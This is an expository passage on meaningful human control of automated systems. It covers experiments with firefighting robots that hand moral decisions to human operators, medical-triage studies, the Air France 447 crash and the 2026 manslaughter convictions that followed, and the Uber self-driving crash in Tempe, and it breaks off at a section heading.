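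This ordering provides the best defence of variable autonomy. Methnani and colleagues require the person who receives control to be "capable, available, and authorised", so they don't claim that a switch is enough. They also warn that this person may not respond, and that too much information can overload her. Authority is still essential, because by this ordering a person who can't change what a machine does should not be responsible for it.

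The abilities of people and machines also change during operation. A rescue-robot operator may drive well until a second task distracts her, and a robot may navigate well until dust covers its sensors. A fixed division of work can therefore stop being suitable partway through a task, leaving authority with a person or machine that can no longer use it. A system that can move authority during the task can keep it with whichever is able to act, which neither an appeals officer nor a limit set before launch can do.

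The defence is strong for driving and rescue work, where ability can change while there is still time to prevent harm. It is weaker for credit decisions, which take moments and which a bank can often correct later. It also doesn't show that the human should always set the level, because the machine may have to take over from someone who has become unable to act. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only people can bear responsibility, so it can't pass to the machine when control does. The people who designed or approved the rule for switching would have to answer for its effects.

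For authority over the level to count as meaningful control, several other conditions have to hold as well:

- The holder has enough time. The interval between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which a change would help is longer than she needs to notice, understand and act.
- She knows what the machine is doing, what it can't do, and what will happen if she changes the level.
- She has a better alternative, such as a mode that still works or a safe way to stop.
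- The machine obeys her and doesn't immediately reverse the change, except under limits that people have justified and told her about in advance.
- Her responsibility extends only as far as her ability and authority, she has accepted it, and a record shows who was in control and why.

Apple's representatives met none of these conditions and had no authority over the algorithm. The motorway driver may meet all of them for 39 miles and then no longer meet the first when a lorry stops in front of her. Her authority to take the wheel does not show that she has control at that moment. She could still be responsible for an earlier decision, such as choosing to stop watching the road when she knew that the car often missed stationary vehicles.

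## Firefighting robots that hand moral decisions to people

The fire brigade in Rotterdam sends remote-controlled robots into burning buildings that are too dangerous for firefighters. A robot working there alone would sometimes face a moral choice, such as whether to put out a fire before bringing out the person lying near it. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) describe a design in which the robot passes such choices to a human operator and makes other decisions itself. Methnani and colleagues had argued that variable autonomy would give the operator meaningful control, and Verhagen and colleagues also looked for a way to measure whether this design does so.

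In this design, the robot estimates the moral sensitivity of each decision, meaning how strongly the choice could affect somebody's welfare, rights or values. The operator decides if the estimate is above a set threshold, and otherwise the robot does. The operator can overrule this assignment by taking a decision from the robot or giving one back.

The design is mixed-initiative, like the EMICS software in the Birmingham experiments. EMICS changed the mode when the robot was making poor progress, but the firefighting robot hands over a decision because of what is at stake, even if it could carry out either option well. The operator can reallocate individual decisions, but the designers set the threshold.

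### Putting a number on moral sensitivity

To build such a robot, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, worked with the Rotterdam brigade on four decisions:

- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire;
- whether to extinguish a fire or evacuate people first;
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire;
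- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured person.

Expert firefighters named the features that matter most for each decision. In a survey, 54 people then rated the moral sensitivity of different situations from 0 to 6, and the researchers fitted a formula to the ratings for each decision. The formula for extinguishing or evacuating first is

M = 2.20 + 0.31V − 0.41Sₙ − 2.22Sₛ + 1.73Lᵤ

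M is the predicted moral sensitivity and V is the number of victims. Sₙ is 1 if smoke is spreading at normal speed, Sₛ is 1 if it is spreading slowly, and both are 0 if it is spreading fast. Lᵤ is 1 if the source of the fire is unknown and 0 if the robot has found it.

Suppose there is one victim, the smoke is spreading fast and the source is unknown. Then

M = 2.20 + 0.31 + 1.73 = 4.24

The survey had also asked how comfortable people would be if the robot made the decision. On average, comfort turned into discomfort at a sensitivity of about 4.2. The researchers therefore built one robot with a threshold below this point, at 3.5, and a more autonomous one with a threshold above it, at 5.0. The same decision can go to a different party depending on which robot is in the building:

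| Situation | Predicted sensitivity | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One victim, fast smoke, source unknown | 4.24 | Human decides | Robot decides |
| Four victims, fast smoke, source unknown | 5.17 | Human decides | Human decides |
| One victim, fast smoke, source found | 2.51 | Robot decides | Robot decides |
| One victim, slow smoke, source unknown | 2.02 | Robot decides | Robot decides |

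An unknown source adds as much to the score as five or six extra victims. This weighting comes from how 54 survey participants rated the situations, not from an ethical argument. The robot therefore responds to their average judgement, which may differ from that of the operator, the brigade or the people in the building.

The formula for rescuing a critically injured person shows how much depends on the threshold. If the temperature is above the safety limit and the victim is far from the source of the fire, M = 6.47 − 0.05R, where R is the number of minutes before the building could collapse. With 40 minutes left, M is 4.47, and the more autonomous robot would decide by itself whether to send a firefighter into a dangerously hot building. It would hand that decision to a person only once fewer than 30 minutes were left.

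### What five experts would count as control

Before the experiment, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman held an online focus group on how to measure meaningful control in such a team. The five experts came from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, and all had published on meaningful human control. The discussion drew on signal detection theory, which sorts a person's responses by whether there was something to respond to. Here it applies to decisions that the robot has kept for itself:

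| | Operator takes the decision | Operator leaves it to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| The decision is not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of sensitive decisions that the operator takes back. Suppose the robot wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions, and the operator takes back seven of them along with 21 harmless ones. Her hit rate is 70 per cent, although only a quarter of her interventions were necessary.

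Two of the experts said that the hit rate matters for meaningful control and that unnecessary interventions hardly do. This is reasonable for a single decision, since a false alarm only means that a person decided something the robot could have handled. It is less convincing over a whole mission. An operator who took back every decision would have a perfect hit rate, but the robot would no longer reduce her workload as intended, and she might make mistakes from overload.

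All five experts thought that misses caused by overload indicate a lack of meaningful control. One described overload as "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility", a mismatch that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against. If the operator simply didn't realise that a decision was sensitive, the experts wanted to know why. She might have lacked training, or the robot might have given her no way to find out, in which case responsibility could lie with its designer.

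The experts also warned against inferring control from results, because a robot can do the right thing by luck and an operator in full control can make a bad choice. They thought meaningful control was a matter of degree, saw no point in setting a pass mark, and preferred to see every part of a score rather than only the total. In an example from Verhagen and colleagues, an overloaded operator might do badly only at interacting with the robot, while an inexperienced one does somewhat better at that but is weak in three areas. The overloaded operator gets the lower total, which hides the fact that her problem may be easier to fix.

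### Two robots and three kinds of explanation

In the 2025 experiment, 72 people each supervised both robots, called Brutus and Titus, in a simulated office building with 14 rooms. They saw the building from above as a grid, had up to 15 minutes per task to rescue everybody, and communicated with the robot through buttons and messages. The researchers varied the order of the robots and swapped their names so that neither practice nor the names would bias the comparison.

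Whenever a decision came up, the robot described the situation and the options, gave its sensitivity estimate and announced who would decide. Each participant also received one of three kinds of explanation:

- nothing further;
- a chart showing how much each feature, such as the speed of the smoke, had contributed to the estimate;
- a chart showing the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

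The researchers scored meaningful control with five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Experienced control:** answers to seven questions about matters such as time pressure and comfort with decisions.
- **Involvement:** the share of correct answers to quiz questions about the fire and the victims, asked while the task was paused.
- **Understanding of the robot:** the share of correct answers to quiz questions about what the robot had done and how it allocated decisions.
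- **Interaction:** how often the participant intervened, or held back, correctly.
- **Responsibility:** how morally responsible participants considered themselves and the robot.

The final score is the lowest of the five measures. This method comes from research on automated cars and treats control as only as strong as its weakest part. Someone who feels in charge but does not know what the robot is doing should not get a high score. The drawback is that the score does not reflect improvements in the other measures. If a participant's lowest measure is understanding, at 0.5, and better explanations raise her interaction from 0.6 to 0.9, her control score is still 0.5.

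Understanding of the robot was most often the lowest measure, in 39 per cent of cases. Some quiz questions for this measure tested memory for details, such as which victim Brutus had found in office 1. An operator could forget such details and still know when to overrule the robot, so the score may understate how much control some people had.

### Less autonomy, slightly more control

The less autonomous robot scored higher on control and on moral trust, which covers qualities such as being ethical and sincere:

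| | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions given to the human | 70.62% | 18.58% |
| Meaningful control score | 50.58% | 46.90% |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in the robot's competence (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |

The differences in control and moral trust were statistically significant, but the difference in trust in competence was not. Participants also agreed more with how the less autonomous robot allocated decisions, and they overruled it less often. Neither the robot's autonomy nor the type of explanation detectably affected the proportion of victims rescued, and most participants rescued everyone.

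The gap in control is under four percentage points, and the scoring rules may account for part of it. For the more autonomous robot, Verhagen and colleagues treated 4.2 as the correct threshold, so participants lost marks if they let the robot keep a decision at or above that level. For the less autonomous robot, they counted every intervention as inefficient. A participant who never intervened would therefore have got full marks for interaction with the less autonomous robot and lower marks with the more autonomous one. Interaction was the lowest measure in 19 per cent of cases with the more autonomous robot but in only 1 per cent with the less autonomous one.

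Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively correct threshold exists. They expect a different threshold would have changed little, because the threshold affected only this part of the score. But a threshold of 5.0 would have made the more autonomous robot's allocations correct by definition. The results for moral trust and agreement don't depend on the 4.2 threshold, so they are firmer evidence that participants favoured the less autonomous robot.

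Participants rarely corrected the more autonomous robot, although they needed only to press a button. When it kept a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or more, they took the decision back only 27 per cent of the time on average. If 4.2 is the right threshold, that figure is their hit rate.

Explaining the possible consequences made people take back more decisions than either of the other explanations did. With the more autonomous robot, this effect grew once sensitivity was above about 4.1, but the effects of the other two explanations did not. One participant who had been shown the consequences said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". Another, who had received no further explanation, didn't understand how the robot calculated sensitivity and so judged each situation separately.

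Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take on more moral responsibility when they see the consequences, and recommend that robots explain them. The behaviour fits this conclusion, but a list of things that could go wrong might also make people more nervous about leaving a decision to a machine. The overall association between explanation and behaviour was weak. The researchers also wrote the consequences beforehand, using their knowledge of the task, while a robot in a real fire would have to work them out.

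The explanations made no significant difference to the control score. But taking back more of the right decisions raises the score only if interaction was a person's weakest measure, so this result doesn't show that the explanations are useless for control. When the explanation showed the consequences, interaction was the weakest measure in just 4 per cent of cases. Experienced control was the weakest more often than with the other explanations, perhaps because people who took on more decisions felt more pressure.

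### A difference that almost half the participants missed

Only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78 per cent) noticed the difference between the two robots after supervising both. One robot gave people about seven in ten decisions, and the other gave them fewer than two in ten. Participants worked with both in a single session of about an hour, and each robot announced who would make each decision.

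The figure may slightly overstate how many people were unaware. The researchers asked an open question about differences between the robots, so some participants could have sensed that one was more independent without mentioning it. But the robots behaved identically apart from the threshold, and the decisions came one at a time while participants were watching a fire, so they could easily judge each allocation without counting how many decisions they were making overall.

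An operator who doesn't notice the level of autonomy has no reason to object to it. Suppose a supplier's software update raised the threshold of a fire brigade's robot from 3.5 to 5.0. The operator would make about a fifth of the decisions instead of most of them, and she might not realise it. Like the supervisor in the city purchasing office, she would keep her formal authority while somebody else reduced her control.

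A display showing how many decisions the robot has recently kept for itself might help, though the experiment did not include one.

The finding about which robot people prefer is also weaker because some participants missed the difference between the two. Of the 38 who noticed it, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. This is some evidence that people want to be involved in moral decisions, but the 22 make up less than a third of all participants.

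### Triage with too few beds

Two studies of medical triage tested similar ways of dividing moral decisions. In van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, seven people with healthcare experience sent simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The participants worked under three arrangements:

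- the software gave advice and the human made every decision;
- the software kept the routine cases and passed the moral dilemmas to the human, who could change this;
- the software decided everything, following values that the human had given in a questionnaire, and nobody could overrule it.

Under the second arrangement, which is closest to the firefighting robot's, participants valued the power to overrule the software and liked the faster pace, but most struggled to keep track of the patients. When the software gave a bed to one of its patients, participants had one fewer for theirs, so they felt they had to watch everything.

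This shows a weakness in judging decisions one by one. Giving the last intensive care bed to a severely ill patient may be routine when nobody else needs it, but it creates a dilemma if another arrives a minute later. Friday, the office assistant in the Electric Elves project, had a similar problem when it evaluated each of 50 postponements separately.

Participants seldom read the explanations during the task. One, who was watching the software decide everything, said reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Participants still described the explanations as useful afterwards, so asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor test of whether they will use it. When the software decided everything, they felt uncomfortable and not responsible for its decisions, even though it was applying values they had chosen. Wood would say that people can control a machine through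 limits they set in advance. These participants did not feel that they had such control, though that does not show they lacked it. The study had seven participants and tested the arrangements in a fixed order, so it is better at revealing problems than at ranking the designs.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) used a similar triage task to test a different way of measuring control. They distinguished subjective control (whether people feel able to direct the team), normative control (whether the team's decisions follow official guidelines) and moral control (whether those decisions match the person's own values). Participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and complied better with the guidelines when the software advised them or when they assigned it some of the patients. They reported a lower moral load when the software handled all the patients on their instructions.

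Keeping the three components separate preserves information that would be lost by using only the lowest score. Interpretation is still a problem because a team can follow guidelines by coincidence, so Van den Bosch and colleagues treat compliance as weak evidence of control.

In the shared-work arrangement, the human chose which patients to give to the software. In the firefighting experiment, the robot made the first allocation and the human could correct it. None of these studies compared the two directly, and Verhagen and colleagues list that comparison as future work. It would help show whether people keep better track of decisions when they choose which ones to delegate.

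### Decisions the robot never scores

Most evidence on the firefighting design comes from people who aren't firefighters. Participants in the 2025 study came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and 68 of the 72 were under 35. They faced time pressure, but no lives were at risk. Professional firefighters might intervene more readily or trust the robot less.

Verhagen's doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), reprints the experiment and adds a study of navigation, not moral decisions, with a small physical robot. The robot proposes three next destinations, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there. Four people tried it in person and crashed less than with a joystick, but explored fewer rooms and found fewer victims. A firefighting expert who watched videos of both systems liked the proposals but wanted the operator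 to be able to take full manual control at times. The allocation of moral decisions has therefore still not been tested with a real robot and working firefighters.

Such a test would also have to deal with a robot that misjudges the situation. In the simulation, the formula that allocated decisions also determined which interventions were correct. If it left out something important, such as a victim's disability, neither the robot's allocation nor the participant's score would reflect the mistake. The experiment shows how people respond when a robot's threshold is too high, but not whether they can recognise a moral decision that the robot has wrongly rated as harmless.

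A robot may also make morally important choices that its designers never listed as decisions. Brutus and Titus always went to the nearest unexplored office, without calculating a sensitivity score or asking the operator. In a real fire, the order of the search could determine who is found alive.

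## Air France Flight 447: a sudden handover and the question of blame

In the firefighting experiment, the robot told participants who would make each decision and described the options. But airline pilots may have to take over within seconds, without knowing why. This happened to the crew of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when the autopilot switched itself off at night over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

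Search teams recovered the flight recorders in 2011 from a depth of 3,900 metres. The BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, used them to reconstruct the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report* (2012).

### What the computers normally prevent

Control of an A330 is mixed-initiative. The pilots can switch the autopilot on or off, and it also switches itself off if the flight computers don't have two sets of air data that agree. After that, only the pilots can switch it back on.

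Even with the autopilot off, a pilot controls the wing and tail surfaces through computers, which translate the movements of a small sidestick according to a set of rules called a control law. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Under normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back.

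If the computers reject the speed readings, alternate law replaces normal law. Some protections remain, but the one against stalling disappears, and the pilots get only a synthetic voice warning, "Stall, stall". On Flight 447, the same fault switched off the autopilot and removed the protection that would have limited the effect of a pilot's mistake.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The other co-pilot, who was monitoring from the left-hand seat, had more than twice as many. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced co-pilot his deputy, and hadn't responded clearly to that co-pilot's worries about the storm clouds ahead.

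Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes outside the aircraft that measure air pressure so that its computers can calculate airspeed.

| Time since the autopilot switched off | What happened | Who or what had control | What the crew could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Level flight at 35,000 feet | Autopilot and automatic thrust | Turbulence was likely, but the speed readings were normal |
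| 0 seconds | Autopilot and automatic thrust switched off; alternate law began | Right-hand pilot, without stall protection | An alarm announced that the autopilot was off, but no message gave the cause |
| First 11 seconds | He pulled the nose up, and the stall warning sounded briefly | Right-hand pilot | Both pilots noticed that the speed readings were wrong |
| 31 seconds | The aircraft had climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots | Right-hand pilot | The left-hand speed display was correct again |
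| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously | Right-hand pilot, who chose full thrust and kept raising the nose | They could hear the warning, but among other alarms |
| About one minute | The aircraft was close to its highest point, 38,000 feet | Right-hand pilot | All three speed displays agreed |
| 92 seconds | The left-hand pilot took control, and his colleague took it back almost at once | Briefly the left-hand pilot | Neither explained what he was trying to do |
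| 97 seconds | The captain returned, and the stall warning soon stopped | Right-hand pilot, though the aircraft was already stalled | The speed readings became invalid again, and the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 263 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea | Both pilots had moved their sticks at once during the descent | The crew had never mentioned a stall |

At one point the aircraft was climbing at about 7,000 feet per minute, which an airliner at that height can do only by losing speed. The left-hand pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The right-hand pilot lowered the nose, but not by enough to stop the climb.

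The stall warning then misled them. The computers ignore the angle-of-attack sensors when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, a rule meant to prevent false alarms. In the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit, so the warning stopped when the danger was greatest. When the right-hand pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. The warning failed the simplest part of the tracking condition, that a system should register a danger when it is present.

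Investigators and court experts disagreed about how long the crew had to save the aircraft. The BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain came back. The Paris Court of Appeal later relied on experts who said that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its height when he returned. Recovery was certainly much easier in the first minute and became steadily harder after that.

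### Taking over without knowing what is happening

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The pilots knew where they were and what the weather was like, but not why the autopilot had disconnected. The fault display listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not their cause, the failed speed measurements. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The right-hand pilot reduced thrust shortly before the continuous stall warning and again after it began, so he may have thought they were flying too fast. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and made it harder to notice anything else.

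The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from automation in an emergency has to act on very little information.

The captain's return shows how quickly this knowledge goes out of date. He had been away for less than ten minutes. When he came back, the aircraft was at about the same altitude as when he left, and his two colleagues told him that they had lost control and tried everything. To diagnose the stall, he would have needed to ask what had happened and in what order, but he did not have time.

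According to Bainbridge, a person can work out what is wrong if the process can be left alone for several minutes, but the response has to be automatic if the process fails within seconds. In between, operators can "buy time" with actions they have practised so often that they can do them without thinking.

Flight 447 was an in-between case because Air France had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, but the crew never called for it. The BEA studied earlier losses of speed readings in cruise and found that those crews never carried out the emergency manoeuvre either.

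### Skills that automation leaves unused

Bainbridge's central irony is that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they couldn't automate. These include taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. But manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who spends years watching a machine can become a beginner again. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that people need these skills even if they only monitor, because otherwise they wouldn't know what to look for.

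The two co-pilots had never learned to handle a stall at high altitude, which they needed to do on this flight. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with advance notice. Airline training at the time included no manual flying at high altitude. At cruising height, an increase of about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack is enough to set off the stall warning. Some months earlier, both men had practised losing their speed readings in a simulator, but without the many fault messages that appeared in the real event.

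Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impossible. She also recognises that no instructor can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. The BEA found that pilots also don't learn in a simulator how they will react to a shock, because they more or less know what is coming.

This loss of skill matters for any machine with variable autonomy. The better the automatic mode works, the less often people use the manual one, and the less able they are to use it when they have to. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The rescue-robot experiments could not have detected this loss because each run lasted only a few minutes.

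### Losing track of the mode

Mode confusion means that an operator is wrong about which mode a system is in or what that mode will do. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots of automated airliners in the 1990s, found that even experienced crews could lose track of modes. The risk was greatest when the automation changed mode without a pilot's command, because the crew then had no particular reason to check.

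Two such changes may have contributed to the loss of Flight 447. One was the change to alternate law, which the left-hand pilot read out, but the BEA thought that his colleague might not have understood what it implied. If the colleague still believed that the aircraft could not stall, the warning would have made no sense to him.

The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer, also changed. The bars vanished when the speed readings failed but, unlike the autopilot, came back automatically when two sets of readings agreed. Before the fault, they had guided the aircraft to hold its altitude. Afterwards they were in a mode that holds a rate of climb or descent, and just before the continuous stall warning they were set to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. Small letters on the display showed the new mode, but neither pilot read them out. The BEA considers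 it likely but unproven that the right-hand pilot followed the bars, believing they would keep him level.

A clearer example is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots used the same knob to set either an angle or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. They probably meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, but with the other mode selected the autopilot descended at 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steeply, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Nothing had broken, and the autopilot did what that mode was designed to do. Investigators considered confusion between the modes one of the most likely explanations, though they could not prove it.

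### The moral crumple zone

When the BEA published its findings on Flight 447 in 2012, American news reports concentrated on the pilots. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses this coverage as an example of a wider pattern, in which a person who had only limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology, because people continue to think of it as sound and see the nearest operator as the faulty part.

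Her other main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

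The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted, although nobody's death was directly attributed to the accident.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission identified problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that "human error" nearly always meant the operators' errors, not those of the people who designed the control room or the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe.

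She finds a more formal version of this in aviation. The authorities certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. No certificate covers how well the pilot and the software work together, so if that cooperation fails, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do.

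Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public about two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly just after a widely reported accident, when people want an explanation and the operator is the most visible person involved. She thought drivers of partly automated cars would probably be the next operators to be blamed in this way.

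### From acquittal to conviction

French prosecutors could not charge the pilots, who were dead. The only defendants were Air France and Airbus, and the case against them almost failed several times. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but the Paris Court of Appeal sent it to trial in 2021 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). In April 2023 the lower court acquitted both companies, finding that they had been imprudent but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash (*Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, Claims Journal, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal, but they appealed ten days after the ruling.

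On 21 May 2026, after an eight-week second trial, the Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum 225,000 euros, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults on which the conviction rests. Airbus committed four:

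- It did not provide a message telling the crew at once what had caused the failures.
- It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It rated the loss of speed readings as "major" instead of "hazardous", a category that would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to warn airlines about the icing of the probes.

The court found that Air France had failed to train its crews properly for this emergency and had not made good use of other crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. It held that each fault had contributed to the deaths, indirectly but with certainty.

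The two courts therefore disagreed about causation. The companies blamed pilot error, and Airbus argued that the pilots' mistakes had broken the causal chain between its own conduct and the crash. The Court of Appeal replied that the companies' failures had shaped what the pilots did. Its reasoning is close to that behind the tracing condition, under which people who made earlier decisions can be responsible as well as the last person to touch the controls.

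Some of these links are stronger than others. The pilots said within about 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, so a message from Airbus would partly have told them what they already knew. It might still have reminded them of the right procedure, rather than leaving them with what looked like a series of unrelated failures. The case on training is more convincing, because other crews had also failed to apply the procedure and nobody had recognised this as a risk, though the BEA thought that instructors could not have reproduced every form the failure might take.

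The verdict is not yet final. Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, in *AF447 Flight* (2026), and pointed out that the judgment contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France said it would appeal too. Both appeals still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third trial was possible if the court found fault with the judgment, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

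A second conviction followed in September 2026, in a case that had taken 12 years. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that a Paris criminal court fined Swiftair the same amount for involuntary manslaughter after an aircraft it owned crashed in the Sahel in 2014 with 116 people on board.

### What the verdict means for Elish's argument

The conviction shows that blame can move from operators back to organisations. Elish was writing about public opinion, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability, so the conviction doesn't refute her. It also fits her account of the Therac-25, where months of inquiries directed attention to the manufacturer. The president of the victims' association said that the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots. The French pilots' union SNPL, which had joined the case as a civil party, said in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that the accident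 could not be reduced to an isolated human error.

But the verdict came 17 years after the crash, and each company's fine equalled a few minutes of its revenue. A moral crumple zone that protects a company's reputation for that long has already given it most of the benefit. Safety improvements did not have to wait for the courts. The BEA, which does not assign blame, made 41 recommendations on subjects including pilot training and cockpit design.

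A stronger objection to Elish is that the pilots made serious mistakes. The BEA called the right-hand pilot's first stick movements "abrupt and excessive". He kept raising the nose after the speed readings had returned and while the stall warning was sounding. Neither co-pilot explained his intentions clearly to the other. Elish herself writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall.

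Investigators can identify a moral crumple zone only if they already know that the operator has received more blame than he deserves. The concept can give them a reason to look beyond the operator, but they can't use it to predict what they will find. They can also blame a manufacturer without excusing a pilot, since both may have been at fault. The court's phrase "solely and entirely responsible" may go too far in the other direction, though nobody else was a defendant in that trial. In its summary, the court rejects the claim that *only* the pilots caused the crash, but that is not a finding that they did nothing wrong.

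Blame is better divided by comparing this crew with others. Pilots in earlier incidents also doubted the stall warning and failed to use the procedure, which suggests problems with the training and the design. Surprise at the sudden takeover was also normal, and the BEA found the pilot's first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand. It found it harder to explain why he kept the nose up, and no aircraft in the earlier incidents had strayed far from its path. This is evidence of an individual mistake, although he had full authority over the aircraft without having been taught to fly it by hand at that altitude.

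## Uber, Tesla and the driver who must take over

The pilots of Flight 447 had about a minute in which recovery was fairly easy, but a driver who has to take over from a car may have two seconds. Elish expected drivers of partly automated cars to be among the next people blamed for failures they could hardly control. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 was one test of that prediction. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk.

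Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber vehicle operator, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

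### The last six seconds in Tempe

Control of the car was mixed-initiative. Vasquez could switch the system off by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob, and the system could also switch itself off. It did so about 19 minutes before the crash, with an audible alert, and she took the wheel three seconds later. She then switched it back on, and it gave no useful warning when she next needed to take over.

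| Time before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Laser sensors switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Reclassified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Reclassified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
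| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Switched off because the operator had taken the wheel | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that an unknown object with no history was stationary, and normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. The software also didn't assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to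 cross there.

Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard in some emergencies. If avoiding a collision required more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, about three quarters of the car's maximum on that road, the software waited for one second. Engineers called this "action suppression". They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to intervene. But the operator got no signal that the pause had begun. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

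Uber's system turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The standard braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

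### What the operator and the company did

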